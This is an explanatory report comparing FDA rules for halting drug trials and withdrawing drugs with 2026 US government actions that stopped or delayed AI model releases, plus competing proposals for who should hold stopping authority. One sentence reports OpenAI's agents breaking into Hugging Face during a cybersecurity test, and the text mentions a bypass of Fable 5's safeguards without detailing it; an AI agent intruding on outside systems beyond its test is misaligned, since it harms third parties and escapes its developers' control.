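The FDA can also terminate the application. The sponsor must then end all trials under it and recall the unused drug, according to the eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*.

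### Why researchers fix stopping rules in advance

A committee that checks the results repeatedly has several chances to be misled by luck. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. After 143 patients per group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other. This difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that a useless treatment would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were more than twice as large, so the difference was no longer significant.

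Suppose researchers test a useless drug at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten tests it rises to 19%. If the five tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but it is lower because each test includes the patients from the earlier ones. Researchers who kept testing forever would eventually get a significant result for any useless drug.

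To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, statisticians set a stricter threshold for each look. The threshold applies to the *z*-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). For a single test at the 5% level, the threshold is 1.96. The table gives two sets of thresholds for five looks, both named after the statisticians who proposed them. *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, a set of statistics lectures by Zhang, gives the same values to within rounding.

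| Look | Share of data | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Chance that a useless drug would pass it at that look | Pocock threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 2.41 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% | 2.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% | 2.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% | 2.41 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% | 2.41 |

The O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look *k* is 4.56/√*k*, which makes stopping very hard at first but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked earlier. The trial stops early only if the drug's lead is already so large that it would pass the final test even if the remaining patients did equally well in both groups.

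This strictness is sensible because early results come from few patients, who may be unusual, and from staff who are still learning the procedures. It also requires few extra patients. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, checking the results five times with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds raises the maximum number of patients by about 3%, compared with 21% for Pocock's. However, Pocock's thresholds stop a trial of an effective drug sooner on average.

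The choice of stopping rule can determine whether a trial ends early. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots from stroke patients, which planned to enrol 690 people and look at the results four times. At the first look, after 174 patients, the *p*-value was 0.004, below the planned limit of 0.0125, and the researchers stopped enrolling. The trial would have continued under O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which required a *z*-score of about 4.05 at that point, because a *p*-value of 0.004 corresponds to a *z*-score below 3. The looser rule seems to have worked well, since the estimated benefit barely changed when the researchers added results from the other 47 patients who had already joined.

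The FDA wants the committee's written charter in place before anyone analyses the results, and ideally before the first patient joins, to keep researchers from picking a threshold that suits those results. The thresholds are only guides, so a committee may let a trial continue past one if, for example, the drug seems to work but its side effects are still unclear.

Some committees have no numerical rule. The committee for FEAST, a trial of rapid fluid treatment for severely ill African children, had to find "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better, according to *When enough is enough*. This standard leaves more room for judgment, but outsiders cannot calculate how often it would stop a trial by mistake.

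### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a committee stops a trial too early for harm, patients may lose a useful drug, though the sponsor can often test it again. Waiting too long may let the drug kill volunteers. If the committee stops too early for benefit, doctors may start giving a useless drug to everyone with the disease. Stopping early for this reason also tends to exaggerate the drug's benefit, because a trial is most likely to stop when luck has made the drug look good.

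The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, tested whether encainide, flecainide and moricizine could prevent sudden death in people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors knew these patients were more likely to die, and the FDA had approved the three drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats. The investigators were so confident the drugs would do no harm that they proposed a statistical test that could detect only a benefit.

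According to the University of Washington, the monitoring committee also insisted on a threshold for harm. In September 1988, before that threshold applied, the committee saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. It had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided to continue the trial either way. The result had a *z*-score of −3.43, which would have crossed the harm threshold of −3.22.

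By April 1989 there were 35 such events in one group and 13 in the other. The committee asked which group was taking the drugs and learned that it was the one with 35. After checking that nobody had mislabelled the pills, it decided to discontinue encainide and flecainide. Between the two meetings, the drug group had 16 more events and the placebo group had 10. The lecture concludes that committees should know from the start which group is taking the drug. Not knowing did not make this committee more objective, because its members could still assume that the drugs were helping.

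Moricizine had looked safer, so researchers continued to test it in a second trial, which could be stopped on weaker evidence of harm. They accepted a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug was harmful, but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it was beneficial. The second trial ended after 15 patients on moricizine died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 on placebo.

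Requiring less evidence to stop a trial for harm is not always best. The FDA notes that if a drug seems to be saving lives, it may be worth measuring a possible side effect more precisely before deciding whether to stop. *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop* argues that a trial should also require stronger proof of benefit when the treatment is invasive, hazardous or very expensive.

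### Six volunteers in London

The power to stop a trial is of little use if everyone has taken the drug before the first person falls ill. On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412, an experimental antibody, to six healthy young men and a placebo to two others. The German company TeGenero was developing the antibody to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. *TGN1412* reports that a contract research company ran the trial for TeGenero.

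The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes of receiving the antibody, all six men were ill. The antibody had set off a "cytokine storm", in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling molecules that cause inflammation throughout the body. All six needed intensive care and survived, but some suffered permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*.

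Britain's medicines regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial, so requiring official permission did not prevent the disaster. The animal tests had been misleading. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose, but human immune cells reacted much more strongly to the antibody. *TGN1412* also criticises the researchers for doing too few tests on human cells and paying too little attention to a small release of cytokines in monkeys.

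Even with the same mistaken dose, waiting between volunteers would have spared most of them. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of a severe reaction, and the reaction appears before the next person's turn. If researchers dose all six together, they should expect 6*p* severe reactions. If they dose one at a time and stop after the first reaction, they should expect 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶:

| Chance of a severe reaction per person | Expected reactions, all six together | Expected reactions, one at a time |
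|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.47 |

Staggered dosing therefore helps most when a reaction is common and appears quickly. It does little against reactions that are rare or appear months later.

After the disaster, an expert group chaired by the pharmacologist Gordon Duff recommended that researchers dose the first volunteers one at a time and observe each before continuing. It also recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest amount that seemed safe in animals. The FDA's examples of reasons for a clinical hold now include dosing volunteers simultaneously with a drug that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

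### Taking an approved drug off the market

Approval reverses the default again. A company can normally keep selling an approved drug during a dispute over withdrawing it, whereas patients generally cannot get a drug during a dispute over a clinical hold.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long this can take. In 2011 the FDA approved it on early evidence, provided the company ran a larger trial to confirm that it helped babies. The results came out in March 2019. Among about 1,700 women, roughly 11% of both the Makena group and the placebo group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

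That October, an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, but the manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers at the hearing voted 14 to 1 that the drug should not stay on the market while the company did more research. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial's results and two and a half years after the proposal.

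The government can act faster when a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health. The health secretary can then suspend the drug's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The power was poorly suited to Makena, whose main problem was that it did not seem to work.

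A hearing protects a company from losing a good product through an official mistake. But a slow hearing can harm patients, who may keep taking a drug with side effects and no proven benefit. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs approved on early evidence. It also let the agency require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, so that a company has less opportunity to delay the study that could end its sales.

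## How the US government stopped and delayed AI releases in 2026

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two AI models offline the same evening. The department relied on export law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers choose whether to show their models to the government. By comparison, the FDA took four years to withdraw the drug Makena after a trial found that it didn't work.

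### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the work and consult other agencies. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

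Officials also had to design a voluntary framework within the same 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners

News reports often got the timing of the 30 days wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, places them before public release. The difference can be large. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April but kept it from the public, so on the mistaken reading the 30 days would never have begun. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had taken part, the government could have had the model from 8 March, 30 days before the partners did.

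The claim that the order is not an "FDA for AI" comes from a clause stating that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The clause prevents officials from using Section 3 to create such a requirement, but it does not stop them from using another law. David Sacks therefore overstated its effect when he described it as expressly forbidding such a regime. Section 5 also preserves the authority that agencies already have, so the order left the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged.

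A developer has little chance of contesting the NSA director's decision. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, attributes this to the classified record and the lack of a defined standard. But the label itself does not require a developer to do anything. The lack of an appeal would matter mainly if officials began using the label for other purposes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The review could also create a security risk, because federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models that attackers would want to steal. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the work.

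### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

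The letter did not technically ban the models, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

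Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said they had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It added that probably no developer can build safeguards that always work, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

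Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was set out in statute, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The government's reasons came out gradually. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon reported the bypass. In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global,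 2026).

When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but we would need to see the evaluation to know whether that was the government's reasoning.

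The directive took Fable 5, which was already on sale, off the market until officials agreed to its return, much like a clinical hold on a drug.

### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the export-control bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence it would not otherwise need. When a company applies for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that no other department reviewed this one.

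Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

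Mayer Brown identifies three ways in which the letter departed from earlier practice:

- **The controlled item.** The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights.
- **Access as export.** The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
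- **Worldwide reach.** The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown still thinks the department had factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking abilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

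Export controls were also an odd response to a bypass, because anyone who learned the technique could use it, including American criminals, whom the licence requirement did not cover. The directive stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the steps, including public notice, that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether other public models had the same capability. Four questions were about how the shutdown would end: what criteria the department would use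 to lift the requirement, restore public access or grant a licence, how long it would take, and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the statute. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

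### How the models came back

The government eased the controls on Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. Axios, which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes some sense for an export control, because Mythos 5 was going to a short list of known users, while Fable 5 would have been available to anyone.

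On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define what would count as a change in circumstances or a breach, and it promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

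Anthropic published a more detailed list of what it would do. Besides giving government testers early access to its models, it would assign technical staff to work with them, provide computing power for government research and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

The controls lasted 18 days, less than a third of the roughly 60 days that a clinical hold can take if the FDA uses all its time. But a drug company knows in advance how long the FDA has to answer, while Anthropic and its customers did not know on 12 June how long the models would be unavailable. Other developers also could not learn from the settlement how to avoid a similar letter, because the commitments applied only to Anthropic.

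### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

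An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but he hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI released the model to the first partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes officials approving access case by case.

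The government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in July. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that the wider release was due the following week, according to 赵's article *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？* on a Chinese financial news site. On that schedule, the public got access between ten days and two weeks after the first partners.

No law required OpenAI to agree, but the request came less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Developers therefore have reason to expect a directive if they refuse a request, but agreeing leaves them with no formal decision to challenge.

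### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August.

Executive Order 14409 requires the benchmark to be kept secret, but not the framework. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

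Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. According to one of Nolan's sources, the framework defines neither term clearly. National security risks could include biological weapons, so the framework may cover more than the cyber capabilities named in the order.

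Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials can then test roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards, but a serious problem would be harder to fix before the planned release. A group of officials from across the administration runs the review. Yicai reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross share the lead on AI oversight.

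During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it. If this works as described, it addresses internal use, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

The framework does not cover open-weight releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse. It explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. American developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit theirs.

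The table compares what was public about each US action with what a drug company can expect from a clinical hold.

| Action | Reasons | Criteria | Deadline | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold | Written explanation to the company within 30 days | Grounds listed in regulations | 30 days to review a complete response | Ombudsman and dispute procedure |
| Designation of a covered frontier model | General aims in the order | Classified | None for individual models | None in the order |
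| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No details at first, an outline later | None | None | A licence application or a lawsuit |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Progress on safeguards | None for joining or leaving the list | None | None |
| End of the controls, 30 June | Anthropic's commitments | None for imposing them again | None | None |
| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June | Only through an unnamed source | None | None, though OpenAI expected a few weeks | None, as it was a request |
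| August framework | Not published | Not published | Up to 30 days of early access, under the order | Not published |

### Releases since August

In the autumn, the White House put more emphasis on voluntary promises. Trump met the heads of the leading technology companies on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By mid-October, the White House and some of the companies had released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

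On the same day, 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system. Conner was writing about the August framework, which was still secret, while Londono was writing about the public commitment. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

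Developers have continued to release powerful models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. The executive order does not require officials or developers to announce a review. Unless one of them does so voluntarily, the public cannot tell whether officials tested a released model and were satisfied, privately asked for changes, or never saw it.

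## Who should be able to stop an AI release

Under OpenAI's plan, published on 2 June 2026, officials would test the most capable AI models but could not stop their release. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed that the US government should have the power to block dangerous AI models. Two days later, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut down two models. Both companies accept compulsory outside testing but disagree about who should decide what happens after a bad result.

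### What each candidate knows and stands to lose

The table compares six candidates for stopping authority.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it loses by stopping a release | How fast it can act | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and its users' requests | Revenue and its lead over rivals | Within minutes, if it hosts the model | The government |
| Independent committee | Whatever the developer has to share | Little, if the developer cannot dismiss its members | Within a day, if members are on call | The developer, if the committee can only advise |
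| Accredited private testers | What they find with the time and access they get | Future business, if developers choose and pay them | Days to weeks | The agency that accredits them |
| Technical agency, such as CAISI | Test results for several developers' models | The goodwill of companies it depends on for access | Weeks | Its department, the president and the courts |
| National security officials | Secret intelligence about attackers | Little | Hours | The president and the courts |
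| Courts and Congress | What the parties and witnesses tell them | Very little | Days for an emergency court order, months or years for a law | Higher courts, or a presidential veto |

The developer is usually, but not always, the first to learn of a problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Fortune, 2026).

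Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits may lose its lead to a competitor, and it can start again whenever the pressure gets too great.

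Security officials may know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model, something no outside tester would discover. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for the models it reviews. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) argues that a good evaluation needs model access, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, none of which the government currently has.

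CAISI has more of this expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the June order. If an agency cannot publish its findings, the public will not know when its superiors ignore them.

Private testers could add capacity, but Khan doubts that the country needs many of them. There are only about five leading developers, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would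 be less independent of the officials whose decisions they were supposed to check than of the developers.

Courts and Congress rarely know enough to act first. They are more useful as a check on whoever does.

### OpenAI's plan: a test without a veto

Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), once CAISI has the staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would examine their dangerous abilities, their safeguards and the risk that remains. It could recommend changes, but the developer would make the decision and publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

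Khan accepts that OpenAI's aim of avoiding a single gatekeeper is legitimate, but she objects that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI has two teams that each need the full 30 days to test one model, and three developers submit models in the same week, one model will be released untested. She also points out that a disaster cannot be prevented by publishing a warning or undone by suing the developer afterwards. She would rather extend the deadline for a limited time than allow automatic release.

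If the FDA misses its deadline, US drug law allows a trial to begin but does not allow a drug to go on general sale. OpenAI would apply the rule for trials to general release, which exposes far more people to the risk.

The plan does contain one indirect sanction. It would bar federal agencies from using models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer with many government customers would have a good reason to cooperate. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* later repeated that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

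### Anthropic's plan: a power to block, with limits

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen these dangers.

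Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
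- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could seek fines and a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could also seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, ties fines to a company's worldwide revenue, so a large developer could not treat them as a minor expense.

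Anthropic also lists optional safeguards against overreach. The law might require the agency to go to court for every remedy, though it could get a provisional order if a catastrophe was imminent. The law might also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. In that case, officials with secret evidence of danger could do nothing if the evaluator's report was favourable. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and developers would be tempted to look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

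Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, compares the plan with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, whereas Anthropic's framework does not require a developer to get permission before each release. The outside evaluator reviews risk reports that may be six months apart. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a developer could release and replace a version between two reports. The developer would publish a system card with each major release, but would write the card itself.

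With all the safeguards in place, the plan would probably have prevented the directive that Anthropic received two days later, because no published evaluation had found that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe and officials would have had to go to court. Preventing the directive might have been right, but it also shows that Anthropic has an interest in the limits it proposes.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws, such as California's, years before CAISI is ready to replace them.

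### A 72-hour emergency order

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give officials more direct control. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards and that government examiners check whether each developer meets them. Private firms could take over some of this work later. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of a firm's revenue from any one developer.

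If a danger emerged too quickly for the normal standards, the government could use an emergency power:

1. A senior official named in the law orders the developer to stop training, using or offering a model. The order takes effect immediately.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule. It lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period.
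4. The court can uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The losing side can appeal.

Under this procedure, the officials who wrote to Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June would have had to go to court by the same time on Monday. The controls actually lasted 18 days, and the government did not have to present its evidence to a judge.

Three days is not long to prepare a technical case, but officials who order an immediate shutdown should already have most of their evidence. ARI's rule for ordinary disagreements is a bigger concern. Under that rule, the developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Without a deadline, a regulator could hold up a model for months by prolonging the dispute, and never need the emergency power.

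### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already allows officials to stop a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

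A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model. Much like a data monitoring committee in a drug trial, the panel itself cannot stop a model.

The Commission's authority covers only the European market. A developer could withdraw a model there and continue to sell it elsewhere.

| | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan | ARI's plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
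| Who tests | CAISI, plus private auditors | Developer and outside evaluator | Government examiners, later with private firms | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
| Who can stop a model | Only the developer | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The regulator, and named officials in an emergency | The Commission |
| Does release have to wait? | Until CAISI finishes or misses its deadline | No, unless the agency has won a ban | Only if the developer fails a standard or an official orders a halt | No |
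| Main check on officials | They cannot block | Court review and a fixed list of violations | Court review, and expiry of the whole law after nine years | Court review |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal | In force |

### Stopping a model before its release

The power to stop a public release does little about a model that causes harm inside the company that built it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would apply before release. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

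According to Lotz, Anthropic has adopted its own experimental 14-day wait. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A day after the essay appeared, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example,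 a company could stay within a perplexity limit while training its model to be much better at hacking.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how much risk each company creates. Its example limit is a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month, which compounds to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Nobody can yet measure such risks precisely enough to tell 1% from 0.1%, and the group acknowledges that the system would take time to prepare and be hard to run well.

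### Where the bills stand

Congress has not yet enacted any of this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. Khan estimates that the draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the agency to have more trouble hiring experts, who can earn more at AI companies, than paying for computing.

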